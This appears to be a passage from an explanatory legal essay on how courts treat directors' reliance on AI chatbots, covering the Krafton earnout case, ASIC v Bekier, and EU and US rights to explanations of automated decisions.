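The court had to decide whether Krafton had a valid cause for the dismissals and whether it had seized control of the studio. It did not have to find out why ChatGPT had suggested the strategy. A perfect trace of the model's calculation would not have helped Krafton, because the contract prohibited the company's actions even if the advice was sound. The case also did not test the business judgment rule, because the studio's former owners were suing over a contract. The rule protects directors against claims that they managed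 their own company badly.

Kim's chatbot conversations revealed something about his own reasons. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that an executive's prompts may become evidence, and that legal privilege may not protect them if they do not involve a lawyer's advice. Suppose one of the manufacturer's directors had typed "give me arguments for buying this firm" before reading any of the documents. Shareholders could use that prompt to argue that the director had decided in advance, even if nobody could explain the model's answer. Bell expects directors' use of AI to produce a lot of such evidence.

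Australia's first judgment to discuss directors' use of AI came in *ASIC v Bekier*, a case that the corporate regulator brought against former directors and officers of the casino company Star Entertainment. The allegations mainly concerned how they dealt, between 2017 and 2019, with money laundering and criminal links. Justice Lee's remarks about AI are guidance for boards. They did not settle a dispute about AI advice, because ChatGPT did not exist at the time of those events.

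Bell reports Lee's summary of the general rules on reliance, under which directors may rely on management without checking everything, but must make inquiries if they know of facts that would make a careful director suspicious. They also can't rely on management's advice instead of examining an important matter that is the board's own responsibility. Lee also said that the use of AI should be "controlled and transparent", and that boards should adopt formal policies instead of ignoring informal use. This advice would apply to the director from the first section who consults a public chatbot about the sensor firm and tells nobody.

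Under the same rules, if a director on the manufacturer's board had noticed that one customer accounts for 38% of sales, a court might say that this fact alone called for a question about the customer's contract, even though the model's output didn't mention the contract. The court could reach that conclusion without knowing whether the model had missed the clause or had given it little weight.

### People who have a right to an explanation

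Some laws require explanations, but they protect individuals affected by a decision, not the company that makes it. Under EU data protection law, a person subject to certain fully automated decisions can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in February 2025, in a case where a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible account of how the system had used her personal data. A complex formula would not be enough, but a counterfactual explanation, which shows how different data would have changed the result, might be. Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including some used for employment and credit.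 The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for these systems to as late as December 2027. In the United States, lenders that refuse credit must give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. A merger rarely triggers these rights, because the target is a company and the decision is not about a particular person. If the manufacturer buys the sensor firm and then uses a model to choose which employees to dismiss, those employees may be entitled to an explanation. But directors who want to know why a model recommended the purchase have to rely on their contract with the model's supplier.
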